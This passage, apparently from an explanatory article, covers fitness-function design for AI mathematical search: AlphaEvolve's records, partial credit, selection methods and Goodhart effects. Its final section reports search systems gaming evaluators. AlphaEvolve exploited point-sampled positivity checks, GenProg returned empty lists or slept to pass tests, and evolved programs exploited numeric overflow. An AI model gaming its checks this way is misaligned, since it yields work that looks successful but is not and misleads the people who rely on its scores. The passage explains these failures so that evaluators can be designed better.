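Small differences in the formula can make such records meaningless, because a record under one formula may not be a record under another. In a related problem, f may take negative values, so f∗f can dip far below zero. The score can use either the largest value of |f∗f|, which counts deep dips, or the absolute value of the largest f∗f, which ignores them. Georgiev and colleagues list these as two separate problems, and AlphaEvolve reached 1.4688 on the first and 1.4557 on the second. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes another system that trains its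 model as it searches, treats the version that counts dips as the correct reading of the inequality. Under that formula, the functions behind AlphaEvolve's 1.4557 and the older record of 1.4581 both score substantially worse.

### What one example cannot prove

A step function that scores 1.502745 proves that the true constant is at most 1.502745. It can't show how much lower the constant could be, because a lower bound must hold for every possible function. Finite constructions have the same limitation. FunSearch's cap set proves that the maximum size in eight dimensions is at least 512, but it doesn't rule out a set of 513.

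Proving a lower bound is a different kind of task, but it can also be scored. Kim and Pilanci (2026), in *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents*, describe each function by a list of numbers, such as averages and frequency components, and write down conditions that the list of every allowed function must satisfy. A computer then finds the lowest score among all lists that meet the conditions. Because these include the list of every allowed function, the minimum cannot exceed the true constant and is a valid lower bound. It may fall below the constant because some of the lists belong to no function. Each new condition removes some of these extra lists and can raise the bound.

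A false condition can also raise the score, but if some allowed function violates a condition, the resulting number is not a bound. Kim and Pilanci used one AI agent to propose conditions and another to check the arguments and look for counterexamples. They verified the final arithmetic rigorously, but confirming that the conditions are true still depends on human review.

They raised the lower bound from 1.28 to 1.2937, a gain of 0.0137. All the searches since the upper bound stood at 1.50992 have lowered it by 0.0072, just over half as much. The two bounds are still about 0.21 apart, so mathematicians have learned rather little about the constant itself from the long series of new records.

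Problem 6.3 in the same study is a still better illustration. It concerns a different ratio, which is to be as large as possible:

R(f) = ∫ (f∗f)² / (∫ f∗f · max f∗f).

R can never exceed 1, and it gets close to 1 only when f∗f is nearly flat where most of its mass lies. For a constant function, f∗f is a triangle and R is 2/3. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.88922 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. After two other mathematicians reached 0.9016 with gradient methods, the team ran AlphaEvolve for longer and reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 pieces. Over the next year, many systems together raised the record by less than 0.003.

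Crmarić, Kovač and Rupčić (2026), in *Sharpness of the Martin-O'Bryant autoconvolution inequality*, proved that the limit is exactly 1, although those scores might have suggested a limit near 0.97 and a tentative conjecture had put it below 1. They construct functions for which f∗f has an enormous number of separate flat stretches, all of nearly the same height, that together carry almost all of its area. Their explicit example with a guaranteed ratio above 0.99 needs more than 10 to the power 10²⁶ pieces, so no evaluator that stores a list of heights could score it. The proof came from a series of chats with OpenAI's ChatGPT models, and Crmarić and colleagues then simplified it and had it formally verified.

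### One rule for every prime

Sometimes the goal is a rule that gives a good object at every size. In those cases, Georgiev and colleagues used what they call generaliser mode, in which the evaluator runs the same program at many sizes and averages the results.

The main example is the Kakeya set. Let p be a prime, and consider the p³ points whose three coordinates are whole numbers modulo p. A Kakeya set is a subset of these points that contains a full line of p points in every direction, and the task is to make it as small as possible. For p = 5 there are 125 points and 31 directions. For any given prime, a computer can easily check that a set is valid by testing each direction.

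Search mode could find a small set for p = 5, but that result would not show how to build one for p = 101. In generaliser mode, each candidate had to produce a set for each of many large primes, and its score was the average normalised size. Without normalisation, the largest primes would dominate the average, because the sizes grow like p³.

One evolved rule gives a Kakeya set of at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

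points for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. At p = 5 this is 53 of the 125 points. The best earlier result had the same first two terms and a less precise remainder, so the improvement is slight.

The evaluator could test that rule only at the primes on its list. To cover the other primes, the team gave the program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived the formula and a proof. The team compared the formula with the computed sizes at several primes. AlphaProof, a system that writes machine-checkable proofs, formalized the argument.

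This process failed in four dimensions. The size of the set depended on elliptic curves, so there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, and the proof was too hard for AlphaProof. The team had to check the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. Proving that the rule worked for all the relevant primes was far harder in four dimensions than in three, even though the evaluator's task was nearly the same.

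The Kakeya needle problem allows a direct comparison of the two modes. The task is to slide n thin triangles along a line so that together they cover as little area as possible. In search mode, AlphaEvolve beat a known construction by the mathematician Uri Keich within five to ten rounds of evolution, or one to two hours. In generaliser mode, its first rules did worse than Keich's construction, especially for large n. It produced competitive rules only after the team put his construction into the prompt.

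Keich's construction requires n to be a power of two, but the new rules also worked for other sizes. One of them did noticeably worse just past each power of two because it placed the extra triangle far from the others. The team found this by plotting the results for each n. An average over many sizes can hide a failure at a few of them, so storing the separate results is useful even if selection uses only the average.

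Generaliser mode also seems to work better when AlphaEvolve is given less data. When the team wanted a readable rule, they gave it earlier solutions only for small n. They report that this generalised better than giving it more data, perhaps because patterns are easier to see in small cases.

### What a computer can score exactly

Mathematical tasks differ in how much of the goal an evaluator can measure.

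| Task | What the evaluator can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Finite construction, such as a cap set or kissing arrangement | That the object is valid, and its size | Whether a better one exists |
| Function with an extreme value of some ratio | The ratio for one function of a chosen type | The true limit, and whether other types do better |
| Program that must agree with a known function | Agreement on the tested inputs | Every other input |
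| General formula or rule | Its results at the tested sizes | Every other size, and why the rule works |
| Formal proof | That the proof establishes the stated theorem | Whether the theorem says what its author meant |

When a program must agree with a known function, a theorem can sometimes guarantee that a program that is correct on the tested inputs is correct on all the others. The wild formula that matched all five points in the curve-fitting run is a polynomial of degree 5. Two different polynomials of degree 4 or less can agree at no more than four points, so five test points would have been enough to identify the right one if the evaluator had rejected anything of higher degree. When no such theorem applies, the designer can only test more inputs or ask for a proof.

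Proofs pose a different problem because a proof checker only accepts or rejects, which gives a search little indication of partial progress. *SqueezeBench* (2026) gets around this by scoring the bound that a proof establishes. It has ten problems, each with an upper and a lower bound to improve, and a new bound counts only if it comes with a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics. Proofs can improve both bounds, whereas a search for examples can improve only one. In a first round, agents using Anthropic's Opus 5 model got 82 submissions accepted in 18.9 hours.

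A correct proof can still be a bad entry in such a system. One agent formalised the Ellenberg–Gijswijt bound, which limits how large a cap set can be, in a form that took longer than the time budget to evaluate at every size from 59 to 100. The next agent could not have computed the value it was supposed to beat.

### Results over 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues chose their 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and included some with known answers. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. The team moved on to a new problem every day or two. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four researchers, told the magazine that an expert in the relevant field might have reached any one of the results in a few months.

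Most of the improvements were small. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares some of AlphaEvolve's early results with the previous records. The bound for an Erdős problem about overlapping functions went from 0.380927 to 0.380924. The bound for a problem comparing the sums and differences of a set changed more, from 1.14465 to 1.1584.

Many of these new records were also not close to the best possible. By May 2026, agents on EinsteinArena had improved the best known results on 11 of the platform's 15 problems, and the platform had listed AlphaEvolve's result as the previous best for nine of those. Matching a record is similarly hard to interpret, because the search may have found the true optimum or got stuck where people had before.

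The AlphaEvolve team reports that the system did best when the score was smooth enough that small changes to a candidate produced small changes in the score, and that it sometimes struggled otherwise. The team also got better results by running related problems together, such as those with different numbers of points in different dimensions, because a program that works well for one case is often a good start for another.

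Success also depends on the mathematical problem itself. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that need only the right combination of standard ideas, which nobody had yet spent the time to look for. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. They suggest that mathematicians could eventually label problems that resist this kind of search "AlphaEvolve-hard", as a rough measure of difficulty.

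The 23 improvements out of 67 don't give a success rate for mathematics in general, because the team mostly chose problems that they could restate as a bound on some quantity. For many of these, they could work on only one of the two bounds by constructing examples. For kissing numbers, for instance, they could not use AlphaEvolve to find strong upper bounds. The best upper bound in eleven dimensions was 868 when they wrote, and finding better arrangements of spheres cannot lower it.

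## Giving partial credit so that the search can progress

AlphaEvolve did best with smooth scores, but many scores that match the true goal are sparse, and a sparse score gives the search no direction. The usual remedy is to give partial credit by changing the score so that better attempts rank above worse ones before any succeed.

### An exact score with no direction

The standard example is parity. A program receives n bits and must return 1 if an even number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The obvious score is the number of the 2ⁿ possible inputs that the program answers correctly, and only a correct program scores 2ⁿ.

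Any program that ignores one bit, say the last, scores exactly half. The inputs form 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs that differ only in that bit. The program gives the same answer to both inputs in a pair, but flipping one bit always changes the parity, so it is right on exactly one of them. Its score is therefore 2ⁿ⁻¹.

In the six-bit even-parity problem, a program should return 1 when an even number of its input bits are 1, and its score is the number of the 64 possible inputs it gets right. Any program that ignores at least one bit scores 32, whatever it does with the others. A program that always returns 1 therefore scores the same as one that correctly computes the parity of the first five bits, although the second is one operation away from a full solution. A program that returns 1 only when all six bits are 1 scores 33, so selection favors it over the nearly finished one.

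Langdon and Poli (1998), in *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces*, measured how flat this landscape is. They generated 10 million random programs at each of many lengths, using AND, OR, NAND and NOR. About 90% of the programs scored exactly 32, and the best score was 37. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.34, compared with the 4 expected if the programs had answered by coin flips.

The landscape is even worse if programs can use only XOR, the operation that returns 1 when its two inputs differ. Such a program is entirely right or entirely wrong if its answer depends on every bit, and scores exactly half otherwise. Langdon and Poli's *Why "Building Blocks" Don't Work on Parity Problems* (1998) compares this to a needle in a haystack and shows that the share of correct programs falls exponentially with the number of inputs.

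A designer who knows what parity is can repair the score. Six bits give 192 pairs of inputs that differ in a single bit, and a correct program changes its answer on all of them. Suppose the evaluator gives a point for each pair on which the answer changes:

| Program | Correct answers (of 64) | Pairs with a changed answer (of 192) |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns 1 | 32 | 0 |
| Returns 1 only if all six bits are 1 | 33 | 6 |
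| Parity of the first five bits | 32 | 160 |
| Parity of all six bits | 64 | 192 |

For programs that compute the parity of some of the bits, each additional bit is now worth 32 points. A program that gets every answer backwards also scores 192, so the evaluator still needs the original check at the end. The larger drawback is that this score works because its designer already knew the solution. On an open problem, the designer has to guess what a half-finished solution looks like.

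A search can also be improved without changing the score. In *Smooth Uniform Crossover, Sub-Machine Code GP and Demes*, Poli, Page and Langdon give a recipe for solving very large parity problems that combines a new crossover operator, faster evaluation and separate subpopulations. None of these changes what the score measures. Before concluding that a flat score is the problem, a designer should check whether different edits or building blocks would help.

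### Distances instead of counts

The natural score for many geometric problems is a count of successes, and replacing the count with a distance often helps. Problem 6.54 in the AlphaEvolve study asks for seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1, each touching all the others. An evaluator could count how many of the 21 pairs touch and reject any arrangement with overlaps. But two cylinders almost never touch exactly by chance, so nearly every arrangement would score zero or be rejected.

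Georgiev and colleagues instead scored each arrangement by the distances between the cylinders' central axes. Two cylinders of radius 1 touch exactly when their axes are 2 apart, so each pair at distance d adds (2 − d)² to a total that the search minimises. Moving a pair from 2.3 to 2.1 lowers its contribution from 0.09 to 0.01, while a count of touching pairs would not change. Overlapping cylinders also get a finite penalty, so the search can pass through impossible arrangements on its way to a possible one.

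AlphaEvolve reduced the total for seven cylinders to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. The mathematicians who first proved that such an arrangement exists needed about four months of computing for one solution and one month for another. This comparison slightly overstates AlphaEvolve's advantage, because a total of 10⁻²³ is only a starting point from which similar techniques could produce a proof.

With eight cylinders, the total never fell below 0.003, which is consistent with the problem having more conditions than unknowns. Once the position of the whole arrangement is fixed, n cylinders leave 4n − 6 numbers to choose, and n(n − 1)/2 pairs have to touch. That gives 22 numbers and 21 conditions for seven cylinders, but 26 numbers and 28 conditions for eight. A count of touching pairs would have shown only that the search had failed, whereas the distance score also shows how close it came.

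A score close to the target can also mislead. In the "happy ending" problem, the task is to place 2^(k−2) + 1 points, no three on a line, so that no k of them form a convex polygon. Georgiev and colleagues used the number of such polygons as the score to minimise, and AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with just one for every k up to 8. For k = 4, 5 and 6, one is the best possible score, because mathematicians have proved that zero is impossible. For k = 7 and 8 the question is open, and a score of one doesn't show whether zero is impossible or only hard to reach.

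### Penalties for broken rules

A fitness function can also give partial credit by accepting candidates that break a rule but lowering their scores for it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, the study of mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, includes an exchange about one such task, slicing a given set of edges with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts through the space) as possible. A member of the AlphaEvolve team thought the score was too sparse. The search easily reached a certain number of hyperplanes, but then tried new ideas without any sign of whether they were bringing it closer to a better solution.

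The mathematician asked for fractional scores, so that 5.1 would mean six hyperplanes that were close to being five. The team member suggested giving credit to five hyperplanes that slice almost all the edges. The mathematician found this natural but warned that in this problem "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". They settled on a high penalty for each missed edge, which *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* presents as an example of shaping the score to guide the search.

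How high the penalty must be is easy to work out. Let h be the number of hyperplanes, m the number of missed edges and λ the penalty for each, and let the search minimise

S = h + λm.

Suppose there are 200 edges. Six hyperplanes that slice them all score 6. Five hyperplanes that miss two edges, the 99% case, score 5.2 if λ = 0.1, so the incomplete set wins. If λ = 1.5, they score 8 and lose. Any λ above 1 guarantees that the best possible score belongs to a complete set, because adding one hyperplane for each missed edge changes a score of h + λm to at most h + m.

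This guarantee covers only the best possible score, not the path towards it. With λ = 1.5, a set of five hyperplanes that misses ten edges scores 20, much worse than the complete set of six, even if it is a better starting point for the search. A designer can avoid that comparison by fixing the number of hyperplanes at five and minimising the missed edges, as the kissing-number search fixed the number of spheres. The mathematician's warning still applies, because sets that miss one edge may look nothing like a set that misses none.

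Some penalties guarantee that any candidate with a positive score is valid. In Problem 6.52, the goal is to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to N so that for any two chosen numbers a and b, ab + 1 is divisible by a square larger than 1. The evaluator took the share of numbers chosen and subtracted 1 for each pair that broke the rule. Because the share is at most 1, a single violation brought the score to zero or below, but invalid sets with fewer violations still scored higher. AlphaEvolve easily found the best known construction but did not improve on it. Another group then proved that this construction is optimal for all sufficiently large N.

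Even a yes-or-no question can be scored this way. Erdős and Gyárfás asked whether every graph in which each vertex has at least three neighbours contains a cycle whose length is 4, 8, 16 or a higher power of two. To search for a counterexample, Georgiev and colleagues penalised graphs in which some vertex had fewer than three neighbours and subtracted a weighted count of the forbidden cycles from the score. AlphaEvolve found no counterexample with up to 40 vertices.

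Rejecting invalid candidates outright can work well enough when valid ones are easy to find. For packing squares into a larger square, the same team gave every invalid arrangement a score of minus infinity and scored each valid one by the total side length of its squares. AlphaEvolve matched the best known packings for seven numbers of squares between 10 and 50, but fell short for some larger numbers. Rejection also avoids the need to choose a weight.

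### Easy instances first

A designer can also keep the same score and change the order of the tasks. A search that starts with small instances can solve them completely and use the solutions as parents for larger ones. In the parity example, a program that solves five bits is one operation away from solving six. The six-bit score is still flat around that program, but the search has to find only one edit.

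Staging also suits tasks that reward only success. In one experiment, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that guess a hidden function. A program gained 1,000 units for a correct guess and lost 1 unit each time it looked up one of the function's values. The researchers used a series of increasingly complex functions, so even a weak program could gain something on the first ones.

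Staging adds no new quantity to the score, which is an advantage over penalties. But the solutions to small instances may follow a different pattern from those to large ones. For example, Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. A simple construction uses 2n − 2 tiles, but the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up.

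| Grid size n | Simple construction | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 | 16 | 12 |
| 2,025 | 4,048 | 2,112 |

A search that moved on after solving n = 2 and n = 3 would have ended up with the wrong construction. Georgiev and colleagues had a related problem when they scored programs on a wide range of sizes that were all perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found a program that is optimal for those sizes but gives inconsistent results at others.

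### Penalties on program length

Evolved programs tend to accumulate code that does nothing, which makes them slow and hard to read, so many designers penalize length. The penalty gives the search a direction even when all the candidates solve the task equally well, but it can also outweigh performance on the task. Suppose the evaluator adds 0.1 to the error for each instruction. A perfect program with 231 instructions then has a total error of 23.1, and a two-instruction program that makes 20 errors ranks higher with a total of 20.2.

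Langdon and Poli's experiments also show why a strong length penalty is risky. Each of their tasks had a minimum length below which no program was correct, and this minimum was higher for harder tasks. Above it, the share of programs with a given score hardly changed as length increased. A penalty that keeps programs below the minimum makes the task impossible, and the designer usually does not know the minimum.

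Another option is to shorten the program after the search. In *Evolving Code*, Spector describes a loop that makes a random simplification, keeps it if the program does at least as well on the tests, and otherwise undoes it. In his example, 5,000 steps reduced a program from size 231 to size 11 with no errors on any test. He adds that simplifying often helps programs handle new inputs too. For readability, this seems the better choice because it cannot distort the search, but it doesn't help a search that has slowed down because its programs are too long.

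### Selecting parents without a total

Adding up the results on separate test cases can hide the most useful candidates. Suppose three programs have the following errors on four cases:

| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Any rule that picks the lowest total picks B, which solves nothing. A and C each solve half the task, and crossover might combine their working parts.

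AutoDoG chooses parents by lexicase selection, which takes the test cases in random order and keeps only the best remaining candidates on each, without computing a total score. It stops when one candidate is left, or picks at random among those still tied after the last case. A wins if case 1 or 2 comes first, and C wins if case 3 or 4 does, so each is picked half the time and B never is. Lexicase uses a new random order for each parent, so over many selections the population keeps different kinds of specialists.

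In 2015, Thomas Helmuth and Spector tested lexicase on 29 problems from introductory programming textbooks. On one problem, replacing the spaces in a text with line breaks, lexicase succeeded in 51 of 100 runs, while selection by total error succeeded in 8. The advantage was much smaller on some other problems, and both methods failed on several.

Lexicase can be too strict when errors are continuous. If B's errors were 0.01 on every case, it would be by far the best program in the table, but lexicase would still never select it. A later variant, epsilon-lexicase, fixes this by keeping every candidate whose error is within a small margin of the best. Another variant, down-sampled lexicase, tests candidates on a random subset of the cases in each generation and uses the saved computing time to evaluate more candidates. Neither variant helps if there is only one number to compare, as with the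 size of a cap set, or if every candidate fails every case in the same way.

Pareto selection also avoids adding the scores into a total. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and the search keeps every candidate that no other dominates. In the table, all three programs survive. This works well for two or three measures, such as error and length, because the designer gets a range of trade-offs without choosing a weight. With many measures, it eliminates few candidates. If two candidates have independent random scores on k measures, the chance that one dominates the other is 2^(1−k), which is 1 in 2 for two measures but 1 in 512 for ten.

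Novelty search goes furthest by ignoring the goal during selection. It scores a candidate by how different its behaviour is from that of earlier candidates. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested it in 2011 on simulated robots in mazes, where behaviour meant the point where a robot ended up. In a maze with dead ends near the exit, rewarding robots for getting closer to the exit solved the task in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search solved it in 39. The distance score kept rewarding robots that ended up in those dead ends, whereas novelty search stopped rewarding them once a dead end was no longer new.

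The common objection is that novelty alone fails when there are too many ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley found this when they opened an outer wall of the maze, which let robots wander off indefinitely. Novelty search then rarely solved the task and had no clear advantage. Mathematical tasks often resemble the open maze. If behaviour in six-bit parity means a program's full list of 64 answers, there are 2⁶⁴ possible behaviours, about 18 billion billion, and only one is correct. Lehman and Stanley used a smaller description of behaviour, the robots' end points, but choosing such a description is again a design decision.

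### Evolving terms for finite algebras

In *Genetic Programming for Finite Algebras*, Spector, Clark and colleagues (2008) applied partial credit to a problem in pure mathematics. A finite algebra here is a set of three or four elements with one operation, ∗, given by a table. A term is an expression such as (x ∗ y) ∗ z. Algebraists look for terms with special properties because knowing that such a term exists reveals a lot about the algebra and related algebras.

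One example is a Mal'cev term, which is a term m that satisfies

m(x, x, y) = m(y, x, x) = y

for all x and y. In ordinary arithmetic, x − y + z does this. A discriminator term returns x if x and y differ, and z if they are equal. For the algebras in the study, a known theorem guaranteed that such terms exist but gave no practical way to find them.

The test cases were all the inputs for which the definition specifies an output. For a three-element algebra, there are 15 cases for a Mal'cev term and 27 for a discriminator term. The score was the sum of the errors over these cases. Because they cover the whole definition, a score of zero proves that the term is correct, and held-out instances are unnecessary.

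The total number of correct answers could still steer the search in the wrong direction. The single variable x is correct on 21 of the 27 discriminator cases, because it fails only when x and y are equal and z differs, so a search can easily get stuck on terms that behave like x. For the Mal'cev term, x and z are each correct on 9 of the 15 cases, and each solves the cases that the other fails, much like programs A and C.

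In some runs, Spector and colleagues therefore gave more weight to cases that few candidates solved. If a candidate's error on a case is e, and a share r of the previous generation solved that case, the case adds

e · (1 + h(1 − r))

to the score, where h is normally 1. An error on a case that 90% of candidates solve counts 1.1 times, and an error on one that 10% solve counts 1.9 times. With these weights, one run found a Mal'cev term with 18 operations for a four-element algebra, whereas a run without them found one with 28. But the weighted run also used 39 processors and a much larger population, so the weights may not deserve the credit.

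The results for three-element algebras compare well with those of earlier methods. The search times below are estimates, and the term sizes are operation counts for one of the algebras.

| Term | Random or exhaustive search | Genetic programming | Size from algebraic method | Size from genetic programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mal'cev | 5 seconds | 1 minute | 10,060,219 | 12 |
| Majority | 1 hour | 3 minutes | 6,847,499 | 49 |
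| Pixley | 1 hour | 3 minutes | 1,257,556,499 | 59 |
| Discriminator | 1 month | 5 minutes | 12,575,109 | 39 |

Finding a Mal'cev term in a four-element algebra is estimated to take about 1,000 years with random search and 30 minutes with genetic programming. Spector and colleagues calculated the random search figures by assuming that a random term is equally likely to compute any possible function. When they tested this assumption on the easiest case, random search needed more than 20 times as many attempts as predicted, so the figures probably understate how long random search takes. However, the comparison may also favor genetic programming, because they reported only a sample of their successful runs, and some other runs failed.

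Partial credit worked here for a reason that does not apply to parity. Clark, in *Algebraic Terms through Simulated Evolution*, explains that evolution works only if small changes in a term produce small changes in the operation it computes. He gives two conditions that guarantee this and reports evidence that most finite algebras of this kind satisfy both. A mathematician could check such a condition before starting a search, which takes much less effort than discovering the problem through a failed run.

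### The cost of added terms

In *Evolving the Future of Mathematics*, Spector advises people who want to try this on other mathematical problems that the fitness measure need not be perfect. That is reasonable as long as an exact test decides what counts as a solution. But each distance, penalty or weight is another proxy, and a search will optimize it instead of solving the problem if that is easier.

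Another of Erdős's problems shows how adding one term to a fitness function can create the need for another. The problem is whether there is a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. To give partial credit, Georgiev and colleagues measured how unequal the four most similar distances from each vertex were, with 1 meaning exactly equal. A search can lower this error by crowding four vertices together, which makes their distances from a faraway vertex almost equal but brings the polygon no closer to a solution. The team therefore scaled each polygon to a diameter of 1 and divided the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side.

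This stops the crowding, but it also rewards polygons for having long sides. Under the published formula, where lower scores are better, a regular polygon with 20 sides scores about 42. A true counterexample with 20 sides, the shortest 0.1 long, would have an error of 1 at every vertex and a score of 100. Selection would therefore prefer the regular polygon, which does not solve the problem. AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance, but none in which every vertex has four. Because the score can favor a regular polygon over a true counterexample, that failure is weak evidence that no such polygon exists.

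## How evolved programs exploit a proxy score

A score can mislead a search even if it is right on average, because selection picks the candidates with the highest scores, and a candidate can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it. This is one mechanism behind Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave its usual wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

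### Selecting for error

Suppose a candidate has a true value V, and the evaluator makes an error E, so that the score is

S = V + E.

Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A search generates 1,000 candidates, each with its own V and E, and keeps the one with the highest score.

The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so a search that could select on V directly would reach a true value of about 3.24 on average. The score S is also normal, with variance 1 + 1 = 2 and standard deviation √2, so the best score averages √2 · 3.24, or about 4.58.

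V and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each contributes half of a candidate's score. A candidate with score s therefore has an expected true value of s/2. For the winner, this is 4.58/2, or about 2.29, which is almost 30% less than the search could have achieved.

If the error has a standard deviation of σ, the same reasoning gives an expected true value of s/(1 + σ²):

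| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 10.25 | 1.03 |

A less accurate evaluator leads to a worse winning program with a higher score, so a designer can't tell which of two evaluators is better by comparing their highest scores.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. The effect is larger when the options are close in value. Smith and Winkler corrected their figures for the size of the disappointment in 2007 because of a simulation error, but that pattern held.

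They recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which combines each estimate with what was known beforehand. In the example above, it halves every score. This gives an unbiased forecast of the winner's value, but the same candidate still wins. The adjustment changes the choice only if the evaluator is known to be less accurate for some candidates than for others.

### When large errors are common

When errors are normally distributed, a larger search still selects better candidates on average. The winner among a million candidates has an average true value of 3.44, compared with 2.29 for the winner among 1,000. This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential function.

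Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for every x above 1. A candidate with a high score s then has an expected true value of only about 3/s. The winning score is typically around 40 among 1,000 candidates and over 1,000 among a million, so the winner's true value is close to zero:

| Candidates | True value of winner, normal errors | True value of winner, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
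| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.003 |

As the number of candidates increases, the largest error grows much faster than the largest true value. The winner is the candidate with the largest error, and its true value is that of a candidate picked at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. They studied rewards for training language models, but two of their theorems apply to any selection of candidates that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value of the selected candidates back to the average of the unselected population. If the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without bound as the threshold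 rises.

Both theorems assume that the error and the true value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. In program search, dependence between the two could easily make the results worse, because a program that exploits a flaw often does so instead of solving the task. The candidates with the largest errors may therefore be worse than average.

Which kind of error an evaluator makes is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, language models trained to grade text. The grades mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for the strings of text that one of the models would grade highest. The top grade they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, which is a modest gain for a search aimed directly at the grader's weaknesses.

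Evaluators that run code can be off by far more. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, used a search system called Vesper to place 26 circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best valid total was 2.636. When nothing screened out invalid programs, the top score exceeded 10¹⁰, although no circle in that square can have a radius above 0.5.

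### Bad luck and loopholes

In the model with V and E, the errors are there from the start, and the search only picks among them. But when programs exploit a flaw in the evaluator, every candidate with a certain feature gets a higher score than it deserves, its offspring inherit the feature, and further edits can enlarge the effect.

If the error is random noise, retesting the winner will usually give a lower score. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the winner's average score would drop from 4.58 to 2.29. But if the winner exploits a flaw in the evaluator, retesting it with the same evaluator will give the same inflated score every time.

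Many of the documented cases come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), for which Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated organisms for first-hand accounts of surprising results. They published 32 of the 90 submissions. They think the most common surprise is probably a difference between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. Because the anecdotes were volunteered, they show what causes this difference but not how often it occurs. More recent systems that use language models have added several causes.

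### Rules that the evaluator checks only approximately

Many mathematical conditions apply at infinitely many points, but a program can test only finitely many. Suppose a function on the interval from 0 to 1 must never be negative, and the evaluator checks this at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

is zero at all eleven points, so it passes. Everywhere else it is negative, and at x = 0.05 it reaches −1. If the task is to make the integral as small as possible, f scores −0.5, although no valid function can go below 0. Multiplying f by 1,000 gives a score of −500, and the function still passes. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve exploited this kind of gap, in evaluators that replaced a condition such as positivity with a check at separate points.

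Numerical tolerances leave a smaller gap. An evaluator for circle packing has to allow for rounding, so it might accept any two circles that overlap by no more than ε. A program can then add ε/2 to every valid radius, which raises the total of 26 radii by 13ε. With a tolerance of one millionth, the gain is 0.000013. Some of the best totals that Ishibashi and colleagues list differ by only 0.00001, so a gain this small can change who holds a record.

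Some of the arithmetic errors that evolved programs exploit are very large. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier, with a score that penalised high forces on the plane and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. Lehman and colleagues explain that the programs applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulation recorded a very gentle landing. In Karl Sims's earlier work on simulated swimmers, small errors accumulated when a body part moved quickly, and the creatures evolved to twitch through the water at impossible speeds.

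### Answers that nobody thought to rule out

A degenerate answer satisfies every stated condition but is useless. The standard example comes from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When researchers used it on a broken sorting program, the tests checked that the output was in order but not that it contained the same items as the input. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another project, the researchers limited each candidate's processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

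Experts often leave out conditions that seem too obvious to state. Physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms supplied a well-tested energy model as the fitness function. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected the model, the search found an arrangement that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. In a lens design task, the evolved system performed twice as well as earlier solutions and met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

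Sometimes the designer states a rule, but the evaluator does not enforce it. This happened twice in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which evolved eviction policies by having a language model edit their code. While a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token, or piece of text, in a cache. An eviction policy saves memory by choosing which tokens to drop. Each policy had to return the positions of the tokens to keep, up to a fixed budget. The evaluator measured how well the model then answered questions, but it did not count the tokens.

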